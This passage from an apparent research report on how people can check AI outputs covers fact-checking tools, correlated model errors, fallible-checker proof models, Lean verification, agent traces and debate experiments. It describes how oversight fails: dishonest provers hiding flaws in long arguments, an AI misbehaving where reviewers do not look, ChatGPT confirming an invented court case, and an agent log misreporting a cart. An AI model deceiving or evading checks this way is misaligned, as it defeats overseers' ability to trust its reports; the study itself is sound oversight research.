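An overseer who pastes an AI's sentence into a search engine could have the same problem, since an invented term tends to bring up pages that use it. Searching in neutral words, such as "time limit civil appeal", is probably safer than using the AI's own. However, nobody in these experiments was checking an AI's answer, and court rules, unlike breaking news, have an official source.

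In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them, and their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Reliable sites may have already rebutted the videos' claims, whereas many of the false articles had probably not been rebutted. Time alone does not explain the difference, since searching still raised belief in false articles months after publication.

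### Evidence compared with the AI's conclusion

An AI can shorten a lookup by finding the sources and explaining what they mean. Si and colleagues tested whether people judge claims better with the sources or with the explanation. They used 200 claims, half of them true, that crowdworkers had written using Wikipedia to fool other people. Each of 80 participants judged 20 claims in one of five conditions. Some conditions included ten Wikipedia paragraphs or an explanation that ChatGPT had written from them.

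Overall, people were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. Checking a claim took one minute with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. The explanation therefore looks like the better tool overall, but not when the 22% of claims on which ChatGPT was wrong are considered separately.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong | Average of the two |
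|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 66.5% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 61% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 64.5% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 65% |

People who read a wrong explanation did worse than people who had nothing to read. Some said they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the topic. Showing the passages alongside the explanation did not clearly solve the problem, although participants who saw both spent as long on each claim as those who saw only the passages. Each figure in the column for wrong explanations is based on only about 70 judgements, so the differences between the last two rows and the passages alone could be due to chance.

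When participants resisted a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. In one case, ChatGPT said a claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried was false, then gave details that confirmed it. A reader can spot that contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes, but this check works only when the AI makes a visible mistake. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and people were less accurate on those claims.

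Jain and colleagues found a similar pattern with a newer fact-checker in their study of Gemini's sentences, where quotations helped raters more safely than verdicts did. They compared nine forms of assistance on the 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was least confident. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with search results and selected quotations, the only form that gave a significant improvement. Search results without the quotations did not help. Neither did a pair of opposing arguments, though these didn't mislead people either. Several warnings on the page that the fact-checker could be mistaken did not stop raters from relying too much on its reasoning and verdicts. (Some debate experiments give the judge verified quotations for the same reason.)

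The quotations may have been safe partly because the researchers counted the fact-checker as wrong whenever its overall verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were good.

Their method of combining people and AI depends on identifying which sentences people need to check. The AI fact-checker assessed each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable assessments that agreed with the most common verdict. If that share was 62% or less, the crowdworkers' majority verdict replaced the AI's. This raised accuracy, but many errors remained. The fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 that went to people. Its confidence was above 62% for the other 125 or so, more than half of its errors, so the crowdworkers' verdicts could not correct them.

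The gain from adding quotations, from 89.3% to 91.3%, is also hard to interpret because practice may account for part of it. The raters who saw quotations could include people who had taken part in earlier rounds, and in a later round, practised raters without any help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they reported results on, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

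### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues tested whether these problems disappear when people have enough time and the whole internet. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Participants gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants recorded their screens and could not use chatbots. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, which GPT-4 had written.

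One question was which of two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral was better. The translations differed only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, and GPT-4 stated that the first means "cry" and the second "scream". Someone who picked out that claim could look up both words in a dictionary. Checking the rest of the sentence would not help them choose.

Participants got 74% of the questions right without the list and 73% with it. They would have scored 75% by accepting every answer unread. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though by less. The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. Confirming the shared words of the funeral sentence could raise confidence in this way without providing any evidence about the choice.

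Offering some participants $15 for each right answer did not remove the problem. The list of questions did not help either, perhaps because experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead to anything useful.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing an AI's answer and also got 73% right. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, and two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers had not assigned people to this group at random, and the group was too small for firm conclusions.

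People with equal scores can still differ in how useful they are as checkers. Suppose someone who has not seen the AI's answer is right 73% of the time, whether or not the AI is right. On two-choice questions, this person would disagree with 73% of the AI's wrong answers and 27% of its right ones. Someone who defers to the AI would catch none of the wrong answers. The questions that mislead an AI probably mislead people too, so the benefit of answering independently would be smaller in practice. It still seems sensible for an overseer to do an important lookup before reading the AI's answer, when the question is clear enough, but Recchia and colleagues did not compare the two orders in a randomised test.

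### Automatic fact-checkers

Software can do lookups too. Wei, Yang and colleagues published the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE) in 2024. In SAFE, a language model splits an answer into single facts, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops those it considers irrelevant, and uses web searches to check whether the rest are supported. SAFE agreed with crowdworkers on 72% of facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76.

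The step that drops facts can hide errors. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that critics found this step removed many claims SAFE could have verified. A person who sees only SAFE's list of problems cannot tell whether an unlisted claim passed or was never checked. Recchia and colleagues adapted SAFE to their own questions and found no improvement over asking a model directly.

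According to *EAVer* (2026), most newer systems still split an answer into claims, then search for evidence and verify each claim separately, often finding the same pages repeatedly. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes VeriFastScore, a system designed for speed, which extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass after another program has collected the evidence.

Research reports by AI agents are harder to check because one claim may depend on several long papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a fact-checker that summarises whole documents and then asks follow-up questions about details the summaries left out. On their set of claims from research reports, it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE. Their fact-checking agents helped revise the labels in that set, and this may have favoured their system, but the system also did well on other sets.

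A fact-checker built on a language model may also share the errors of the model it checks. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will accept the same false claim. If the models accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

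If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, 4% of false claims will be accepted by both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average the researchers found for models' answers, that rises to 8%. The second model would then miss twice as many of the first one's errors as the overseer might expect.

The researchers tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. Judging by their answers, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims on average. Choosing models from different developers' families helped surprisingly little. When the researchers read verdicts from the models' internal states, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But pairs from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, and pairs from different families still both accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the internal states,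 the share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as their similarity.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives more support for mixing model families. It tested models as checkers of solutions to problems, and found that those good at solving the problems were more likely to pass a wrong solution if it came from themselves or their own family. The two results are compatible, because Gorbett and colleagues gave both models a fixed claim that neither had written. A model may be especially bad at finding faults in reasoning that resembles its own.

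An overseer can expose some of these errors without knowing the answer by asking a checker separately about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" must be wrong about one. Checking for such contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared. It cannot expose an error when both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

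The models in this study judged claims without searching for evidence. A fact-checker that searches has evidence that neither model produced, so its errors should depend less on what the models learned in training. But two fact-checkers that read the same bad web page can still make the same mistake, so the overseer needs to see which pages they used.

### Court citations that nobody looked up

Citations to court cases are among the easiest claims to check. A citation normally gives the names of the parties and the volume and page where the decision appears. Legal databases contain nearly all published decisions, so a search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the case does not exist. The administrator could do this check in a few minutes without understanding the law.

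Lawyers have nevertheless filed invented citations in court. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline. His brief cited several decisions that did not exist. When he had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, it had said yes. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases and could not find them. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyer, the colleague who had signed the brief and their firm $5,000.

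The lawyer told the court that his firm's research service did not include the federal cases he needed. He was in much the same position as the administrator whose database subscription lapses, except that he could have used another database or a law library. He felt he was checking the case by asking ChatGPT about it, but the system that had generated the fake case was likely to generate a false confirmation too.

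Errors of this kind are evidence against the idea that missing knowledge explains most false acceptance. The lawyer did not know whether the cases existed but could have found out, as could the people in the maze experiments. A firm could address this by requiring whoever signs a brief to attach the first page of every case it cites.

Finding the case shows only that it exists. An AI can cite a real decision for something the court never decided. Searching the text will show whether a quotation is genuine, but someone has to read and understand the decision to know whether it supports the argument. The administrator can therefore reject an invented case with confidence, but she cannot be as confident in approving a real one.

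### Claims that a lookup cannot settle

Some claims, such as the one about the court clerks' habits, may have no written source. Most false stories go unchecked, and professional fact-checking is shrinking slightly. The Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* counted 437 active projects on 1 June, down from a peak of 464 in 2024, and *The Washington Post* has ended its Fact Checker column.

In other cases there are many sources, but they all copy one. Wineburg and McGrew describe a school textbook which claimed that thousands of African Americans had fought for the Confederacy. There is no evidence for this. The author had done her research online, and her sources included the website of an organisation of Confederate veterans' descendants. Someone who later found the claim in both places might think they had two sources, but the textbook would add no evidence if its author had just repeated the website.

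Repeating a claim makes even professionals more likely to believe it. In *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, 199 content moderators rated news headlines, some of which they had seen earlier in the same session. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones, and the effect was about as large for false headlines as for true ones. An overseer who finds the same statement on five pages should check where each page got it before counting that page as support.

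An overseer can check a claim that something does not exist only by searching for it and failing to find it. If there is no exception to the appeal deadline, every search for one will find nothing. If there is an exception, a search that would find it with probability s still misses it with probability 1 − s, so finding nothing multiplies the odds that there is no exception by 1 / (1 − s). A search that would find half of all exceptions only doubles the odds, while one that would find 99% multiplies them by 100. Unless the court publishes a complete list of exceptions, the administrator does not know how thorough her search was, but she can ask a lawyer what a thorough search would cover.

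Finally, some sources are open to everyone, but only experts can interpret them. The administrator could download a paper on control theory and still not know whether it supported an AI's claim. Even specialists find this hard. Huang and colleagues recruited researchers with doctoral-level expertise, each the first author of at least one peer-reviewed paper in their field, to check claims in AI-written reports on their own subjects. The team already knew whether some of the claims were accurate, and the specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. Four in five of these known claims contained a planted error, so a specialist who called every one unsupported would have scored about 80%.

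The specialists did much better when fact-checking agents gave them specific evidence to assess. Whenever an agent disagreed with the current verdict, it submitted its evidence, and the specialist decided which side had the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the known claims reached 90.9%. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing the claims again. But the specialists understood the papers, so they could use the agents' evidence. Given the same evidence, the administrator would have two technical arguments and no way to tell which was based on a correct reading of the papers.

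## Breaking a long check into steps a person can carry out

An overseer can have every fact a check requires and still fail because the check is too long. A timetable of 200 talks contains 19,900 pairs. Someone who spent ten seconds on each pair, looking for a speaker due in two rooms at once, would need 55 hours and would probably start skimming well before the end.

Rearranging the work can make it manageable. If 100 speakers give two talks each and the overseer sorts the talks by speaker, only 100 pairs are left to compare. But the overseer could make a mistake on any of those pairs, so a review made of many easy steps can go wrong more often than any one step does.

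### A powerful prover and a fallible checker

Zhang and colleagues adapted their model of this trade-off from interactive proofs, a branch of computer science in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover. They replaced the classical verifier, a program that never makes mistakes, with a person who does. Their prover is a possibly dishonest AI with unlimited computing power.

The claim under review stays the same throughout. In each round the person chooses something to check, the AI supplies the details, and the person carries out the check. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, or if the rounds run out before there is enough evidence to accept it.

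Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly.
- c is the lowest probability that the person does the check correctly.
- a is the lowest probability that an honest AI gives an adequate answer when the claim is true.

To be safe, the model treats every botched check of a false claim as a pass. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

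q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check divides it by q̄. The person accepts the claim when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the risk of false acceptance they are willing to take. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. If q is one half and the person never makes mistakes, each pass doubles the evidence, so the fifth pass takes it from 16 to 32 and the person accepts the claim. If the person does each check correctly only 90% of the time, q̄ is 0.55. Five passes then bring the evidence to about 19.9, so the person needs a sixth.

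With this rule, the probability of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the AI says, because evidence for a false claim cannot grow on average. Each check multiplies the evidence by 1/q̄ with probability at most q̄, and otherwise reduces it to zero. A quantity that starts at 1, never goes below zero and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

The person accepts a true claim with probability at least the product of a × c over all the checks needed. For the person who is 90% reliable and needs six checks, this minimum is 0.9⁶, or 53%, even if the AI always answers well. At 99% reliability, five checks would be enough and the minimum would be 95%.

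A review can therefore have too few checks to exclude false claims, or so many that the person's mistakes lead to true claims being rejected. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the person is about 98% reliable on each check, and a false claim passes a correctly done check at most 20% of the time. With two to 11 checks, the chance of accepting a false claim stays below 10% and the chance of rejecting a true one stays below 20%.

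These guarantees depend on numbers that nobody has measured, and no people took part in this research. The value of c has to hold for every answer the AI might give, including an accurate answer laid out so confusingly that the person misreads it, so an average success rate from a user study would not be enough.

### A schedule with twenty requirements

Suppose an AI proposes a conference schedule, and the organiser writes 20 requirements the schedule must meet, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". The schedule breaks one of them. The organiser picks a requirement at random, checks it against the original records, and then picks again from the full list.

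Each check misses the broken requirement with probability 19/20, so n checks all miss it with probability (19/20)ⁿ. This falls below 5% at the 59th check. But if the organiser wrongly fails a sound requirement 1% of the time, a correct schedule passes all 59 checks with probability 0.99⁵⁹, or about 55%, so the organiser would reject almost half of all correct schedules.

The table compares this with checking every requirement once. It assumes that the organiser always recognises the broken requirement on reaching it.

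| Method | Chance of missing the broken requirement | Chance of rejecting a correct schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 random checks | 36% | 18% |
| 59 random checks | 4.8% | 45% |
| All 20 requirements once | 0% | 18% |
| All 20 once, with a second look at each apparent failure | 0% | 0.2% |

Checking everything once is better on both counts and takes a third as much work as 59 random checks. Rechecking each apparent failure takes very little work and removes nearly all the false alarms, as long as the organiser doesn't make the same mistake twice. If the organiser also sometimes overlooks a broken requirement, it makes sense for a second person to check the whole list.

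Random checks do even worse on longer lists. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the organiser would need 332 random checks to reduce the risk of false acceptance to 5%. With only 20 checks, the rule would reject every schedule, good or bad.

Random sampling works best when errors are common and the list is long. If a tenth of the entries in a database are wrong, 29 random checks have a better than 95% chance of finding at least one wrong entry, whether the database has 1,000 entries or a million. A sample can therefore show that an AI's work is generally careless, but it is a poor way to rule out a single fatal error. An overseer who never checks the same item twice still has to check 95% of a list to have a 95% chance of finding its only error.

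When an overseer has time to check only part of a list, choosing items at random also keeps an AI from predicting which ones the overseer will check. An AI that learned its reviewers always read the first page could be careless or deliberately misbehave on the second.

### Freivalds' test of a matrix product

For some claims, there is a way to make one error visible in half of all random checks. The best-known example is a test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose an AI states that the product of two square matrices A and B is C. The overseer can test this without multiplying A by B:

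1. Write down a random list t of zeros and ones, one for each column.
2. Multiply B by t, then multiply A by the result.
3. Multiply C by t.
4. Reject C if the answers to steps 2 and 3 differ.

Suppose the AI gives [4 6; 10 13] as the product of A = [1 2; 3 4] and B = [2 0; 1 3], where a semicolon starts a new row. The true product is [4 6; 10 12]. With t = (0, 1), step 2 gives (6, 12) and step 3 gives (6, 13), which exposes the error. With t = (1, 0), both steps give (4, 10), so the check misses the error. Two of the four possible lists expose it.

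A random list exposes any wrong product at least half of the time. If C is wrong in row j and column k, changing the kth number in t from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two answers in row j by exactly the size of the error, so the difference can be zero for at most one of the two choices. Five tests with fresh random lists have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing the error. A correct product always passes if the overseer's arithmetic is right.

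Checking one random entry of a 20 by 20 matrix would do far worse, because the matrix has 400 entries and the check would have only a 1 in 400 chance of finding a single wrong one. Freivalds' test works because each result combines many entries, so an error in any of them is likely to affect it. The test also saves work on large matrices. For two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, the school method takes a billion multiplications, while five tests take about 15 million. The overseer has to choose each list after the AI has committed to C, because an AI that knew the list in advance could construct a wrong answer that passed.

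Zhang and colleagues compare full multiplication with repeated Freivalds tests for 20 by 20 matrices. They assume that a person would carry out the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves a risk of false acceptance of up to 6.2%. Five Freivalds tests reduce this to 3.3% and accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. Four tests would exceed their 5% limit on false acceptance, and six would reject too many correct products. But the advantage of the Freivalds tests depends on their guess about how taxing the full multiplication is. If it is half as taxing as they assume, its risk falls to 3.4% and there is no need to split the check.

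### A proof that a computer can check

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication. It answers a central question in the field, how fast the number of operations has to grow as the matrices get larger. The school method takes about n³ operations for matrices with n rows and columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach. According to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), decades of work had brought the best known exponent down to about 2.371, and many researchers expected the answer to be 2. OpenAI's proof puts it at exactly 9/4.

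One half of this result is that some method gets as close to 9/4 as anyone likes. Several researchers outside OpenAI have proved this half again, and Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* spells out an algorithm. The other half is that no method can do better, which nobody could confirm by trying out methods, however many they tried.

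An overseer can check the exponent without following the 111 pages, because OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean. Lean is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a program can check every step against the rules of logic. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes an outside rebuild of this version, which is about 258,000 lines long. Two separately written checking programs accepted it, with no gaps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

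A person still has to read the formal statement and decide whether it means what OpenAI says it means. Maier did this and found the file short and readable. It defines a method as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, and counts each as one unit. The outputs must equal the true product exactly. The exponent is the lowest growth rate that such methods can approach, and the theorem is that this exponent equals 9/4. If the file had mistakenly left multiplications out of the count, Lean could have confirmed a proof of a quite different theorem, and the programs would have reported no problem.

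Reading the statement also shows what Lean did not check. OpenAI's paper allows methods that use division, but the Lean version does not. Maier explains that this matters little for the exponent, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that divisions can be removed without changing it, at least over infinite number systems. The paper also gives a minimum number of operations for every size of matrix, which the Lean version does not cover. Someone who knew only that Lean had confirmed "the result" might think it had confirmed this part too.

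A formal statement can also be true for an uninteresting reason. OpenAI's paper implies that any circuit that tests a list for repeated entries must be larger than a certain size. This would be trivially true if the formal definition of a circuit were so narrow that no circuit could perform this test. Go Check Yourself ruled this out by constructing a working circuit in Lean.

Others who work with Lean divide the labour in the same way. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, warns that people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals. On Lean's public leaderboard for hard problems, new problem statements are reviewed, while software checks the solutions. This can save a lot of reading. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader checking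 the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

The proof is an example of very hard work that can still be checked. The administrator in the law office could not follow a page of it, but with instructions she could probably install the software and run the check. The short file would be harder for her to check, because she does not know how mathematicians define the exponent. She could look up the definition, but she would have to understand it well enough to compare it with the code.

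### When nobody can find the bad step

Most arguments are not written in Lean, so people have to judge the steps themselves. In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at the research organisation Ought tested factored evaluation, in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, the method could flag some invalid arguments, but verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

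Part of the problem is that wrong rejections add up over many steps. If an argument has ten sound steps and each judge wrongly rejects a sound step 10% of the time, all ten steps pass only 35% of the time. Allowing one or two rejected steps would let more sound arguments pass, but also more arguments with one real flaw.

Some errors can also be found only by reading the steps together. Suppose an AI argues that a time limit runs from the day a party received notice, and that the client received notice on 3 March. In the first step "notice" means formal service of a document, but in the second it means a phone call. Two checkers who each see only one step could confirm the first from the rule book and the second from the phone log. Somebody has to read both to see that "notice" has changed its meaning.

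Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a more serious obstacle in 2020, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. It arises in debate when a dishonest debater presents a long argument for a false conclusion. The honest opponent knows the conclusion is false, and therefore that the argument has a flaw, but cannot find it. The dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

Splitting an argument into steps small enough to examine can leave an error just as hard to find. Suppose the argument has 1,000 steps and exactly one is flawed. If the judge asks about any particular step, the honest debater has to admit that it is 99.9% likely to be sound. The judge could pick steps at random, with repeats allowed, but would need 2,995 picks for a 95% chance of reaching the flawed one, and would then have to recognise a flaw that a more capable AI had missed.

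In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a theoretical solution. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives each one a probability, but does not have to say which one is false. The prover can then dispute a probability, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover cannot tell true smaller claims from false ones any better than the estimator can, it cannot reliably show that the estimates are wrong. Under the proposal's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses.

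One of those assumptions is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion much. Long chains in which every step has to hold are not stable. If 100 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being sound, the whole chain has a 37% chance, but if each step has a 99.9% chance, the chain has a 90% chance. The theory therefore fits arguments with several independent lines of support better than long deductions. Experiments are still needed to find out whether debate helps human judges in practice.

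### Checks that take skill

A reader who has all the relevant facts may still be unable to check even a short argument. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, distinguishes two kinds of check in university mathematics. A bounded check takes little effort and does not require anyone to redo the work. For example, a student who could not solve an equation can still substitute a proposed solution and see whether the two sides match. An unbounded check requires nearly as much competence as doing the work, as when a student must decide whether a step in a proof is valid or whether a formula is a suitable model of population growth.

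Osano cites a 2003 study by Annie and John Selden in which undergraduates had to decide whether purported proofs were valid. Their accuracy could be poor, and they sometimes relied on a proof's format and symbols instead of its logic. Osano also cites research that found only a weak link between how well students think they understand technical material and how well they do. A reviewer may therefore follow every line of an argument and feel satisfied without realising that they haven't checked its logic.

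A student may have the definitions and the whole proof on the page but lack the skill to apply the definitions. More time might not help. This case does not fit neatly into either category of the hypothesis, because the student cannot check the proof by procedure but is not missing a fact that could be looked up. People who design reviews have to consider skill separately, for example by testing whether reviewers can find known errors.

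That skill may also fade if people stop doing the work themselves. In a field experiment that Osano describes, nearly a thousand secondary school students practised mathematics with or without an AI tutor. Those with unrestricted access did better in practice but worse in a later exam without the tutor. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers did not have this effect. The experiment measured whether students could solve problems, so it is only indirect evidence about whether they could check an AI's solutions.

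AI reviewers may have similar trouble with subjects they do not know well. Zhang and colleagues simulated reviews in which one model defended an answer and a second questioned it before deciding whether to accept it. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers and 15% of its wrong ones, counting only answers that Sonnet never changed. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no longer a sign that an answer was correct.

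Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge or tools to check the difficult claims and challenged only the ones it partly understood. On the same exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 37% of GPT-5.5's wrong answers and 74% of its right ones. But both the answering model and the checking model were different, so we can't tell whether the difference in results came from better knowledge, better reasoning or easier errors.

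### Reviewing an agent's account of its own work

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually gives its user a trace, a record of its steps and reasons, often with screenshots. The trace breaks the work into small pieces that a person can inspect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser for its user. They ran three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 participants.

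In the first study, people used the existing trace while the agent worked on several tasks at once, and they could correct the agent. Even so, the final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes from a website, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. The aquarium task takes only a little arithmetic once someone has the right prices. Participants found the trace long and repetitive.

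In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read the log and believed it, but the cart contained only two. A person could find this error by looking at the cart, without any special knowledge.

The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still make a mistake in carrying it out.

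For the third study, the researchers built a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster with it, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people who had used the old interface. These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but they are a reason not to judge a review tool by how quick or pleasant it is to use.

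In the maze experiments, the highlighted path was what had to be checked, but a trace is only the agent's description of what it did. It may also leave out sources the agent never opened and facts it looked for but did not find. A person can avoid relying on that description by comparing the result with the original request and the cart with the log.

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) tests a system in which several agents each configure one router in a computer network, and software then decides whether the whole job is complete. Before the agents start, the operator lists the observations that would show success, such as two routers each reporting a connection to the other. After the agents finish, the software collects those observations directly from the routers.

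The agents succeeded in 32 of 45 runs and failed in 13. Checking the list of observations gave the right verdict every time. The agents' records of the commands they had run could not establish success in any run, because a router can accept a command without the network behaving as intended.

The researchers then tested whether AI verifiers could notice faulty evidence. They took six sound sets of records and made four altered copies of each. Each copy had one visible defect: an outdated snapshot, output from a command that was not on the list, an observation that a later one contradicted, or a summary presented as a router's raw output. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, assessed every set three times. Both accepted every set, including the 24 altered ones. A simple program with rules for those four defects accepted the six sound sets and rejected all 24 altered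 ones.

The two models performed exactly like an overseer who approves everything unread. They gave the same verdict all three times, so asking them again would not have helped. The program got a perfect score, but the researchers wrote its rules for the four kinds of defect they planted, and it would not recognise a fifth. Zhang, Huang and Qiu conclude that rules, rather than a model's judgement, should enforce any requirement that someone can state exactly.

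The list of observations has a similar limit. If the operator forgets a requirement, the software can mark the job complete even though the network doesn't meet that requirement.

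## When debate between AIs helps a judge

In a debate, an opposing AI looks for the errors that an overseer would otherwise have to find herself. Suppose the administrator in the law office hears one AI defend the 30-day limit for the appeal and another argue that a special 14-day limit applies. If she can't look up the rules, she still has to decide which AI to believe.

Researchers have tested debate with judges who had not read a text, had trouble checking a solution in front of them, or did not know the subject. Many of these judges were language models standing in for people, but a model often knows facts that a person would not.

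### A hidden text and verified quotations

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a set of hard reading comprehension questions about long passages. The debaters had read the passage, but the judge had not read all of it. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people debate these questions, first in one round and then in two. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither version significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

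Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about science fiction stories of about 28,000 characters. Judges couldn't answer from memory because the stories were fictional, and nearly all of them started close to 50–50. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. Judges could ask questions and stop whenever they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

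| Who argued | Judges' accuracy after debate | Judges' accuracy after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over human consultancy was statistically significant (p = 0.04), although the researchers added consultancy partway through the project and did not fully control who took part in which condition. Length alone probably does not explain why debate helped in this study but not in Parrish's, since the human debates averaged only 2.7 rounds. The debaters' skill may have mattered more. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as people did, often repeated itself, and was bad at defending a wrong answer. Judges rejected the wrong answer in 87% of GPT-4's dishonest consultancies, but in only 60% of those by people.

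In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues showed that debates between language models could also help both human and model judges answer these questions. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. The models in all these studies are long out of date, so the studies are now useful mainly for their experimental methods.

Much of the benefit seems to have come from a simple tool. When a debater marks a passage as a quotation, a program searches the story for those exact words and shows the judge whether it found them. This lets a judge who has never seen the story check by procedure whether it contains a sentence, instead of taking the debater's word for it. Kenton and colleagues point out that in one of Khan's comparisons, judges did better with the quotations alone than with both the quotations and the arguments.

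The tool cannot show what a debater left out. Suppose the second AI quotes the court rules to the administrator as saying "the appeal must be filed within 14 days", but the sentence before it limits the rule to appeals against eviction orders. The tool would mark the quotation as genuine, and she would get the wrong deadline. In a debate, the first AI can quote the missing sentence, whereas she would have to think to ask for it in a consultancy.

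Michael and colleagues found this weakness when they examined the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the 25 mistakes in human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. These consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did, so the problem was their choice of passages. Having an opponent did not always solve this problem. In 46% of the 24 mistakes in human debates, the debater with the right answer did not present important evidence when it was needed, and in 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument. A quarter of the mistaken judges stopped after a single round, before any rebuttal.

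A debate also changes how a judge can test a claim that something is absent. If one debater claims that the story never mentions a second spaceship, the judge cannot confirm this without reading the whole story, but the opponent can refute it with one quotation if it is false. If the opponent produces no quotation, that is evidence for the claim, but its strength depends on how well the opponent searched.

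Kenton and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models as judges, using three sets of questions about articles hidden from the judge during debate. Every judge still did best when it could read the article itself. An overseer who can look something up should therefore do that first, and keep debate for sources that are too long to read or that only the AI can access.

### Questions with nothing hidden

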